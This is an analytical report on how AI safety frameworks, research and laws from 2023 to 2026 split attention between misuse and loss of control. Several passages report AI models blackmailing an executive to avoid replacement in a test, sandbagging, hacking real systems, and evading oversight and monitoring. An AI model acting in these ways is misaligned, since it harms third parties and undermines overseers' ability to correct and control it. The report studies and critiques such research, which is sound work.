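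Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, has seven capability levels. Four are about misuse, with two for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, one for hacking and one for manipulating people on a large scale. The other three fall under a combined area for machine-learning research and misalignment. Two of those concern AI that speeds up or automates AI research, which could worsen both misuse and misalignment. Only the remaining level is mainly about the model itself. A model reaches it when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without extra safeguards, the company can't rule out the model "significantly undermining human control".

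That level belongs to a lower tier, for harm that is significant but not severe. This tier requires regular risk assessments, but not the formal safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) that the higher tier requires. The company is stricter about misalignment in another respect. It requires precautions against misuse only when it releases a model to outsiders, but it also requires precautions against misalignment when its own staff use a model for high-risk work, because a misaligned model could do damage inside the company even while it is out of terrorists' reach. Some precautions address both risks, such as strong security around a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), which keeps thieves out and would also make it harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere.

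OpenAI moved in the same direction. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked hacking, weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. In a comparison titled *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic complained that the beta had only one "extremely frustrating" sentence on alignment. The critic found that the April 2025 version prominently covered misalignment in models OpenAI uses internally, but thought the suggested safeguards inadequate.

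Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, called for stricter safeguards if a model either substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed low-level autonomous capabilities. A revision in October 2024 set thresholds for help with weapons and for automating AI research. By 2026 the company was also publishing risk reports, and METR reviewed the section on "misalignment in high-stakes settings" that October.

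| Date | Company | Harm that needs a human culprit | Harm that needs only the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Catastrophic misuse | Low-level autonomy |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Hacking, weapons, persuasion | Model autonomy, in part |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | All four areas | None |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Misuse | Deceptive alignment |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons | Misalignment during internal use |
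| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Hacking, weapons, manipulation | Undermining human control |

None of the three companies removed weapons or hacking from its framework to make room for misalignment. But a framework can grow without any change in how many people work on each part of it, so these lists can't rule out a shift in effort.

### Counts of risks, papers and training data

Catalogues of AI risks show what people write about, which may differ from what they work on. The AI Risk Repository, a database that MIT researchers launched in 2024, collects risks from other publications and records whether each source attributes the risk to an AI or a person. The researchers attributed 51 percent of the 777 risks in the first edition to AI systems and 34 percent to humans. They have since added many more, so the shares may have changed. The label "caused by AI" covers both a biased hiring program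 and a rogue agent.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as effects on jobs. It puts loss of control under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability. People usually use the word "malfunction" for machines rather than living things, so a report can treat loss of control as a serious risk while still describing AI as a tool.

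*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, highlights three research needs that developments over the previous year had made critical. The first is preventing and withstanding misuse, which had grown sharply in hacking and sexual abuse material. The second is the safety of open-weight models, which people can modify and use without oversight, and which the paper estimates are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models. The third is testing and controlling AI that resists oversight, for instance by recognising when it is being tested.

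Two of these three needs are mostly about misuse. The report's advice to policymakers also has separate entries for hacking, biological and chemical weapons, child safety and open-weight models, and one for loss of control. Overall, the report gives more space to misuse, even though rogue agents were widely discussed that year. Some entries are harder to classify. The one on mental health, for example, calls for research to prevent models from reinforcing users' harmful beliefs, which is work on the model's behaviour but not on loss of control. The 2025 edition divided research into assessing risk, building safe systems and controlling them after release. The new edition adds society's resilience to failures and misuse, including the kind of downstream defence that Narayanan and Kapoor favour.

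Counting papers seems like a more direct measure of effort. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams reviewed 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They grouped the papers by technique, but many techniques help against both misuse and misalignment. They also note that companies may keep some research private to avoid helping attackers, which would make misuse work look smaller than it is.

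Training data provides one of the few available counts of safety work on misuse. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) used the published training data of Olmo 3, a family of open models. That data included 2.15 million example conversations, of which 150,000, or about 7 percent, were safety examples. Tice and colleagues say that these came largely from collections about misuse, such as requests for dangerous or toxic material, and that researchers still need open collections about catastrophic misalignment. Leading companies keep their training mixtures secret, and theirs may differ.

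*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of its models adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed. The monitoring samples every token, the small pieces of text a model processes, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. OpenAI requires it for reinforcement learning on all its most capable models. Customers can't misuse a model that is still in training, so monitoring at this stage mainly watches the model's own conduct. The added computing is substantial, but without a matching figure for filters and account checks, we can't tell which kind of safety work gets more resources.

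News about teams is a poor substitute for staff numbers. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the company disputes this and says the team remains. That team assessed catastrophic risks from models, which include both misuse and misalignment. OpenAI had also disbanded its "mission alignment" team in February, so people reading that year's headlines could have concluded that either kind of work was being cut back.

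### What prompted the changes

According to Constantin, OpenAI cited two events as reasons for rewriting its framework when it announced the change in August 2026. Its model Astra might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability, and an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face. The company hadn't been monitoring that model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do.

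OpenAI soon published more work on model behaviour. On September 16, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a system for disclosing cases of misalignment, with six reports from the previous six months. Twelve days later, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for arguing that a training run is safe, including how to investigate misalignment. The timing fits OpenAI's explanation, but the company also needed to reassure lawmakers and the public after the break-in.

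A new capability can call for more work on both misuse and misalignment, as Astra's hacking ability did. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This ability would be useful to a criminal, and it would also be dangerous if the model used it on its own initiative, so OpenAI planned protection against abuse as well as alignment and monitoring. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided the work by stage, with containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and protection against both misuse and misalignment after release.

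When Google DeepMind added deceptive alignment in 2025, it said that it didn't yet know how likely the necessary capabilities were, but that the field should prepare for the possibility. It didn't cite an incident. In its list of changes for 2026, the company noted that it had merged misalignment with machine-learning research, but didn't explain why.

Some changes in how companies divide their safety work come from the law. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet specific obligations under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its risk tiers cover hacking, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the four risks named in the European code. A company may therefore list loss of control because regulators ask about it, whether or not its staff see AI as alive or independent.

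Commercial interest can both encourage and discourage this work. The Singapore report says that doubts about the reliability and security of AI agents have become a barrier to adoption. A company that wants to sell agents therefore has a business reason to make them reliable and secure, even if it worries only that one might delete a customer's files. It also has a reason to do less of this work, because monitoring is expensive and the work can delay releases.

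The contribution of stories about AI is the hardest to judge. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, September 2026) describes AI as an intellect that people don't fully understand and calls for stronger safeguards. The essay appeared after OpenAI announced the new framework, so it can't have caused that decision. But Pachocki recalls spending a night in mid-2023 taking in the prospect of machines smarter than people, and beliefs like that could have influenced the company long before he published them.

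Huxiu's Chinese commentary *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (roughly, "We can't let Silicon Valley's talk of braking AI scare us", 2026) argues that saying AI was "grown" shifts responsibility away from its makers. It says people choose the training data and the measure of error that training reduces, and control whether the AI is switched on. It also traces the fear of rebellious machines to a Western tradition of creations turning on their makers, and contrasts this with the Chinese classic *Liezi*, in which the craftsman Yan Shi takes his lifelike puppet apart. The point about responsibility is fair, but people who choose how a model is trained have all the more reason to check what it learned. The commentary is also not neutral, since it urges China to keep its own pace while Americans debate slowing down.

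Old stories can't easily explain the timing of these changes. *R.U.R.* was more than a century old when Google DeepMind published a framework that treated even self-copying AI as a problem of misuse. The biggest changes over the next two years were in what the models could do and what they had done. Stories may still have helped some researchers notice those changes sooner.

### An agent written into the test

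Researchers can also make misalignment research seem more necessary than it is if they design tests that make a model look as if it is scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute warn of this in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

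A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Researchers who lived with such animals collected impressive examples without checking how often they would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs asking repeatedly for an orange. Funding for this research collapsed after Terrace published his results.

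Summerfield and colleagues see four faults in the research on scheming: reliance on anecdotes, weak comparisons, unclear theory and exaggerated language. In one well-known anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker online and lied to get help with a test meant to keep out bots, but a researcher had suggested the website and did the browsing. In a study of "sandbagging", researchers told models to underperform and the models did, which may show only that models follow instructions.

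Summerfield and colleagues suspect that the sinister stories in some tests are much of the reason the results seem threatening. A model told to reach its goal at all costs, and also to shut itself down, may waver between the two orders, and researchers then report that it resists shutdown. Summerfield's team suggests telling a model to recommend one dessert while also informing it that another is better. If the model wavered, it would be behaving in the same way, but nobody would call it a threat to humanity. The team also objects to words such as "pretending", which one paper on training used 137 times, because a model can play many roles and may have no single identity to hide.

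Their criticism doesn't apply to every study, and they don't claim that scheming is impossible. They think the risk deserves better experiments because it is serious. There are good theoretical reasons to look for scheming, since models could learn deception from human writing and training can reward unwanted behaviour.

In *The Ghost in the Grammar*, the philosopher Costa (2026) takes the objection further and argues that there is no agent to find. Costa's main example is a test published by Anthropic in 2025. Each model played "Alex", a program that managed a company's email. The emails showed that an executive called Kyle planned to replace Alex that afternoon and was having an affair. In the most extreme results, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96 percent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent.

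Anthropic's researchers had repeatedly adjusted the prompts to make harmful behaviour more likely. They wrote that they tried to imply that such behaviour "was the only option that would protect the model's goals". Costa thinks the high rates show how well the researchers built the story. A language model continues text in a way that fits what came before, and these emails were full of betrayal, with a competent system facing a disreputable boss whom nobody could reach. Models also resorted to blackmail when they faced only a threat of replacement or only a conflict of goals. Costa takes the second result as evidence against an instinct for self-preservation.

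In Costa's other example, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a model called Claudius run a vending business for about a month. Its instructions described it as a digital agent but also gave it a name, an email address and a home office. On March 31 it described a conversation with an employee who didn't exist, then claimed to have signed a contract at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' fictional address. The next day it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected, it tried to email security. It returned to normal after it attributed the episode to an April Fools' joke.

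Anthropic said it didn't know why this happened. Costa argues that the model's output mixed fact and fiction because its instructions did. For example, Claudius had been told it was using email, but it was using the messaging service Slack. This explanation is plausible and would be easy to test by running the same shop with accurate instructions and no human-like identity. Costa relied on Anthropic's published account and didn't run such a test.

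Costa would replace the "blackmail rate" with the probability that a model produces a certain text after a certain story. That describes the experiment more carefully, but the figure is still 96 percent. If a company gives the model a working email account, the threat will reach Kyle whether the model has a plan or is only continuing a pattern. Testers can therefore define bad conduct without attributing a mind to the model. In a 2025 report that Costa quotes, Apollo Research and OpenAI say their definition of "covert actions" doesn't depend on the system's intent. Costa objects that the report's summary describes models as "intentionally" underperforming, which is a good reason to correct the summary but not to discard the definition.

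The criticisms matter more for predicting what a model will do elsewhere. A test with only one promising way out is weak evidence of how often a model would resort to blackmail in an ordinary office, where it could complain to someone or do nothing. Researchers have to vary the story to find out. The UK institute did so when it replayed its July 2026 incident and told Claude Mythos 5 that the target was real. This didn't reduce the attacks. The Hugging Face break-in is also hard to dismiss as fiction, because the agents damaged the security of a real company.

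### How developers describe their models in training documents

Costa finds it striking that Anthropic, which presents itself as the company most committed to safety, also describes its models in the most human terms. Anthropic published Claude's constitution in January 2026, uses it in training, and wrote it mainly for Claude to read. In it, Anthropic favours good values and judgment over strict rules, and describes a character it hopes Claude will "recognize and embrace as being genuinely its own".

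OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026. In its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company names faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, followed by harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI usually treats instructions as the clearest sign of what people value, within firm limits that it sets. This describes a good assistant more than a person with convictions, although care and honesty are human virtues too.

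Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents differ less on safety than on the model's character. Anthropic tells Claude to generally put safety first when aims conflict, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight, because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. OpenAI also has its models serve people under human oversight. A company can therefore give its model a personality without trusting it to act unsupervised. Both companies keep some firm rules, but they now explain their reasons more and rely more on the model's judgment.

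Anthropic also has a practical reason for describing its models in human terms, which resembles the account of language models as simulators. In a February 2026 paper that Costa discusses, Anthropic's researchers suggested that if the character a model plays believes people have mistreated it, the model may portray it as resentful, and resentment could lead to sabotage. Costa objects that the researchers admit the character is a linguistic creation and then treat it as a person, but their argument requires only that the model imitates people well. Comparing two companies can't show whether Anthropic's approach makes models safer, because their models differ in many other ways.

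### Training models on text about misaligned AI

If language models imitate their training text, frightening descriptions of AI could affect their behavior without first changing anyone's opinion. Tice and colleagues tested this idea, which researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment, by training four versions of a language model from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems have.

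The baseline version learned from ordinary web text, including its discussion of AI. For the filtered version, the researchers removed most discussion of AI and negative material about other intelligent non-human characters. The last two versions learned from the ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction, which made up about 1 percent of their training data. These documents showed AI systems facing a high-stakes choice, and the systems did the wrong thing in one version's documents but considered it and then did the right thing in the other's.

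The researchers then gave each model short scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. Of the 4,174 scenarios, 2,671 were drawn from articles and similar sources, and the invented documents covered situations like these. The other 1,503 came from textbooks, and the researchers wrote no documents for them, to see whether any effect would carry over. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before the further training that turns a language model into an assistant.

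| Training text | Scenarios the documents covered | Scenarios they didn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding stories of misbehaviour made the model slightly worse in the situations it had read about and no worse in others. Adding stories of good behaviour had a much larger effect, and the improvement extended to situations the stories didn't cover. Removing discussion of AI also helped, but the filter removed neutral and friendly material as well as alarming material, so this result can't show that frightening stories caused the higher baseline rate of misbehaviour.

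The researchers then gave all four models the same assistant training. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the baseline model chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time on the scenarios the documents covered, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI. The model trained on extra stories of misbehaviour now did better than the baseline. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct in later training. When they added such stories only near the end of the initial training, some of the harm lasted. The experiment gives much better support to the idea that examples of good conduct help than to the warning that writing about dangerous AI will produce dangerous AI, for which it offers little evidence.

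The tests also asked models to choose between two written answers, which is very different from acting. The models were too weak for realistic tests in which an AI uses tools over many steps. The researchers couldn't afford to repeat the training to see how much the results varied by chance, and they left out the reinforcement learning that leading companies now use. Models trained on the extra documents about well-behaved AI scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average in tests of general ability.

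The experiment varied whether AI behaved well, not whether it seemed alive. Both sets of invented documents described systems that faced choices and had reasons for their actions. The results therefore don't show how a model would behave if its training text presented AI as ordinary software that makes no choices.

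## Misuse and loss of control in frontier AI policy

An AI company can rewrite its safety framework whenever it likes but can't opt out of a law. If thinking of AI as a creature or a tool affects the law, the effect should appear in which dangers legislators cover and whom they require to prevent them. California and the European Union (EU) adopted rules for the most capable models in 2025, and members of the US Congress were promoting three major bills by December 2026, so there are several texts to compare.

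### Where metaphors can enter policy

In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collects 55 comparisons people have used for AI, including a brain, an alien, a tool and the new electricity. Maas describes five points at which such comparisons can affect policy.

Ideas about whether machines are like people can affect what people build. Soviet philosophers of the 1950s rejected the analogy between people and machines, and Soviet scientists came to treat computers as "tools to think with" rather than "thinking machines". The Soviet Academy of Sciences didn't recognise the label "AI" until 1987. By then DARPA, the American military research agency, was four years into a $1 billion programme to build machines that think.

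Comparisons can also affect who studies a technology and how. A researcher who thinks of AI as an organism may borrow methods from the study of animal behaviour and ask how a model's habit developed and what function it serves.

An issue's name can affect whether it reaches the political agenda, for better or worse. Campaigners against blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines succeeded partly by emphasizing the injuries these weapons cause. The same approach worked less well against "killer robots", so a frightening name doesn't guarantee that governments will act.

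Once governments take up an issue, a comparison can make some remedies seem more natural than others. Officials who call AI systems "products" tend to turn to product safety rules, which may miss risks that arise during development. The Hugging Face break-in is an example, because it happened while OpenAI was still testing the model.

Lawyers and judges also reason by comparison when they apply old law to new things. International lawyers have likened autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals used in war. Each comparison has different consequences for whether an army may lawfully use autonomous weapons.

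Maas shows where metaphors could matter, but he relies mostly on historical cases and other scholars' arguments, which can't show how much metaphors matter. One of the few measurements he cites is a 2011 experiment about crime. People who read that crime was a "beast" tended to recommend tougher law enforcement, while those who read that it was a "virus" put more emphasis on measures like those used in public health. Most people in both groups preferred law enforcement, but the majority was smaller in the "virus" group.

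In Maas's list, comparing AI to a criminal's tool draws attention to misuse by criminals and terrorists, while calling it an autonomous system draws attention to human control and gaps in responsibility. If legislators simply followed one description or the other, some laws would deal mainly with misuse and others mainly with loss of control.

### Both risks in the same rules

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers both. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

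- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The weapons clause covers misuse, the last clause covers loss of control, and the middle clause covers both, because a criminal could leave an agent running unsupervised or an agent could start an attack that nobody wanted. The same threshold of deaths and damage applies to all three.

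SB 53 places its safety duties on developers. Companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must address the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight.

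Developers must report loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception greatly increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. On a literal reading, OpenAI might not have had to report the Hugging Face break-in, which injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage.

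The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how companies can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that follow the code's safety chapter must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation. The clauses on weapons and hacking cover models that make attacks much easier for "malicious actors". The clause on loss of control covers "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

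The code binds only the companies that sign it. Its chairs call it a "voluntary tool" in a statement included in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The AI Act's own duties apply to providers of the most advanced models whether they sign the code or not.

Samwald and colleagues were careful with words that suggest a mind. In their list of tendencies that could make a model dangerous, they put quotation marks around "power-seeking", "goal-pursuing" and "colluding". The list also includes "lawlessness", which means ignoring legal duties that would apply to a person in a similar position. Their definition of insider threats includes AI models as well as disgruntled employees. California's legislators similarly wrote about acts that would be crimes "if the conduct had been committed by a human". Both groups compare the model's behaviour with a person's without treating the model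 as a person.

The American bills borrow from these rules. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, led the original FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) follows SB 53 closely, including the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. It adds help with cyber weapons to the misuse clause and counts only help that isn't publicly available. It also drops the requirement that loss of control injure someone before it becomes a critical safety incident. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong forum post, points out that three of the bill's four kinds of critical incident require no harm.

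The July bill would apply to developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development, and taken in more than $50 million, over the previous three years. Much larger developers would also need regular assessments by licensed outside organisations. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte hasn't formally joined the new version.

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. Under all three, a regulator in the Commerce Department would arrange tests of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff of California, would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model.

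The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in addressing models that act in ways nobody intended. Its three sponsors published an outline in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). According to Hashim and colleagues, the act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies' own staff used them. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties. If the freight company's agent broke into a stranger's server, the developer of the underlying model might have to pay, even though it didn't sell the agent or assign it the job.

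The bill would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, make developers accept "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Most of these measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately.

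| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Misuse | Models beyond human control | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Law in California | Expert help with weapons | Evading control, serious crimes without oversight, deceiving the developer | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones |
| EU code | In use, voluntary | Making attacks easier, large-scale manipulation | People unable to direct, modify or shut down a model | Companies that sign |
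| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Since revised | Help with weapons that isn't publicly available | As in SB 53, but loss of control needn't injure anyone | Large frontier developers |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Power to block unacceptably dangerous models | The same power, plus liability, human oversight and limits on growth | Frontier developers |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Approval before release | The same approval | Developers of advanced models |

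All these rules bind the developer, even where the danger comes from a terrorist or a hacker. Other laws already punish people who build biological weapons or break into computers, so the new rules cover what the developer did to avoid helping them. This fits the version of the tool view that blames the maker, rather than the version that leaves the maker alone, and it runs against Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that such restrictions burden toolmakers instead of malicious users. Legislators therefore don't need to see AI as an agent to regulate the companies that build it, and worrying about misuse hasn't led them to spare those companies.

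SB 53 and the July FRONTIER text both treat misuse differently from loss of control in one respect. Information that a model gives out doesn't count towards catastrophic risk if people can find much the same information elsewhere, so regulators have to consider how much the model adds to what a terrorist could learn from a library. This exclusion has little bearing on a model that escapes control.

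### Statutes in which AI "makes" decisions

Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) is a commentary on the wording of AI laws, not on which risks legislators choose to address. It objects to legislators writing that AI "makes" a decision, because a program only produces an output and a person or organisation decides what to do with it. People also choose the program's training data, its objective and the score at which it raises an alarm. Leaving them out of a law could make it harder to hold them responsible.

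Brookings recommends using verbs such as "classify", "score" and "rank" for AI, and keeping "decide" for people and institutions. Officials could replace "AI verifies identity" with a statement of which contractor uses a face-matching program, which developer trained it, and what threshold it uses for a match. This would also help the people who buy and test the program, since they can't tell from "verifies" how many errors to accept.

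SB 53 defines an AI model as any engineered system that "varies in its level of autonomy" and can infer from its input how to produce outputs that affect the world around it, whether its objectives are "explicit or implicit". By Brookings' standard, "autonomy" and "infer" are both suspect, and the definition doesn't specify whose objectives these are.

Yet the wording leaves responsibility clear here, because the definition only determines which systems the law covers. The duties are in other sentences, whose subject is a company, as in "a frontier developer shall report". If California replaced "infer" with "calculate", the same companies would have the same duties. Even the clause about a model deceiving its developer, which describes the model in more human terms than the definition does, requires the developer to act. Brookings accepts that many state laws already name who must test,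 disclose and monitor.

Wording that removes a system's apparent agency can also create problems. The July FRONTIER text uses the definition of AI in a 2020 federal law, which covers systems that "make predictions, recommendations or decisions" for "human-defined objectives". Brookings would dislike the first phrase but might welcome the second, since it makes clear that people set the goals. But a company could argue that a system pursuing an aim nobody gave it falls outside the definition. The argument would probably fail, because even OpenAI's agents were working on a test that people had set. California avoided the problem by including implicit objectives without specifying whose they must be.

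Brookings' argument is stronger for laws about everyday decisions. Suppose a state gives people a right of appeal whenever AI "makes" a decision about their benefits. A benefits office could have a clerk approve every score the AI produced, then claim that the clerk had made the decisions. A right to appeal any decision in which the office used an AI score would be much harder to evade. The first version is weak because it separates decisions by AI from decisions by people, when most real cases involve both.

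### New names and a new tone

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The government announced a new team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, and said the institute wouldn't focus on bias or freedom of speech.

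The institute kept working on how models behave after the name change, although "security" suggests protection against hostile people. In July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for alignment research. Its researchers published their criticism of scheming experiments the same year, and in 2026 they replayed the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. In December 2026, the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that recent models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

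A list of publications can't show whether the share of staff working on model behaviour rose or fell. Kyle had also said that the institute's work wouldn't change, so he may have chosen the name mainly to suit the politics of the time. The clearest loss was research on bias, which is separate from both misuse and loss of control. The United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute CAISI in June 2025, dropping the word "safety". The SAFE AI Act's sponsors now want to give CAISI power over how fast AI improves.

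In September 2026, a US executive order told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" but left the legal definition of AI unchanged, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained that November in *What's In A Name?*. Taken literally, the order applies the new name even to a program that sorts an agency's mail. Hashim and colleagues report that the administration's task force has given leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. The deadline came from commitments the companies had made and did not result from the name change.

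The name "superintelligence" could still matter if Congress used it in a law without defining it. The Institute for Law & AI warns in its review that courts in many places give legal terms their ordinary meaning, which may differ from what experts mean. Most people would take "superintelligence" to mean a machine far cleverer than any person. A company could then argue that its products fell short of that and the law didn't apply to them, so the grander name might lead to weaker regulation.

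Some officials have also changed their tone. Vice-President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that the future of AI wouldn't be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Reports of his remarks on AI in September 2026 used the word "Frankenstein". In Mary Shelley's novel, Frankenstein is the scientist who makes the creature and then abandons it, so the comparison fits blaming the developer at least as well as it fits fearing the machine. A single word in news reports is weak evidence of what Vance believes and even weaker evidence of what he would support.

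In November 2026, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Earlier that month, China's planning agency had said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards, so the essay may have prepared readers for a decision that officials had already made. The warning was about what models do, so a reader could accept it without thinking that AI is alive.

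### What officials say moved them

The SAFE AI Act's three sponsors gave different reasons for supporting it. According to Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, she objected that AI companies set their own rules even though their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Don Beyer, a Democrat from Virginia, cited recent incidents and expert warnings. Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, said that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before a system goes into wide use, a standard that could equally apply to a drug or a bridge. Jacobs and Maloy support the same bill, although only Jacobs described models as acting for themselves.

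Schiff has used more dramatic language. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) wrote in September that developers were losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" and called this "science fiction come to life". But he also mentioned four years of learning from experts and companies, Congress's failure to regulate social media, and the AI companies' own calls for rules. When he introduced the MONITOR Act in December, he promised "commonsense regulations" in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Politicians can decide on a policy first and then choose frightening or reassuring language to suit the audience.

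Trahan gave a more specific reason for backing an earlier draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to the Institute for Law & AI's commentary on that draft, Trahan cited the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos as a motivation. Those abilities, like Astra's, raise concerns about both misuse and loss of control.

These statements are useful but inconclusive, because politicians give the reasons they expect to persuade people, and few would admit that a metaphor had swayed them. They may not know that it did, since people are often unaware of how wording affects their choices.

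*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent survey of American local officials, which covered 524 elected officials in spring 2022 and another 504 in May and June 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two rounds. Support for government regulation of AI rose significantly, and by 2023 most Republican officials supported it, but the officials' average expectations about AI's effects did not change significantly.

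This doesn't fit the idea that officials first become more afraid of AI and then demand rules. ChatGPT may instead have made an existing worry seem more urgent. Hatz and colleagues can't rule out the influence of other events that year, and the two surveys had different respondents. The questions covered surveillance, misinformation, jobs and war, not loss of control. Across both surveys, 83 percent of officials expected AI to increase surveillance, which is something people and governments do with it. More than half didn't feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, so they might be open to a vivid description, but Hatz and colleagues didn't test that. Local officials also don't write the rules for frontier models.

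### Incidents, copying, lobbying and China

The Hugging Face break-in affected the politics of AI. Two days after OpenAI disclosed it, Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down those systems (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI*, 2026). Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, linked the bill directly to the attack. Two days is very little time to write a bill, though, so the attack may have affected its timing and publicity more than its contents.

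The break-in also can't explain why earlier rules covered loss of control. The EU code was a year old by then, and SB 53 had been law for nearly ten months. A 2025 U.S. Senate bill had listed "scheming behaviors" alongside "weaponization potential" as things tests should look for. The July FRONTIER text is time-stamped the morning after OpenAI's disclosure, and the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) is dated the day of the disclosure. Both include loss of control without requiring harm, so the drafters had almost certainly chosen that wording before they heard about the attack.

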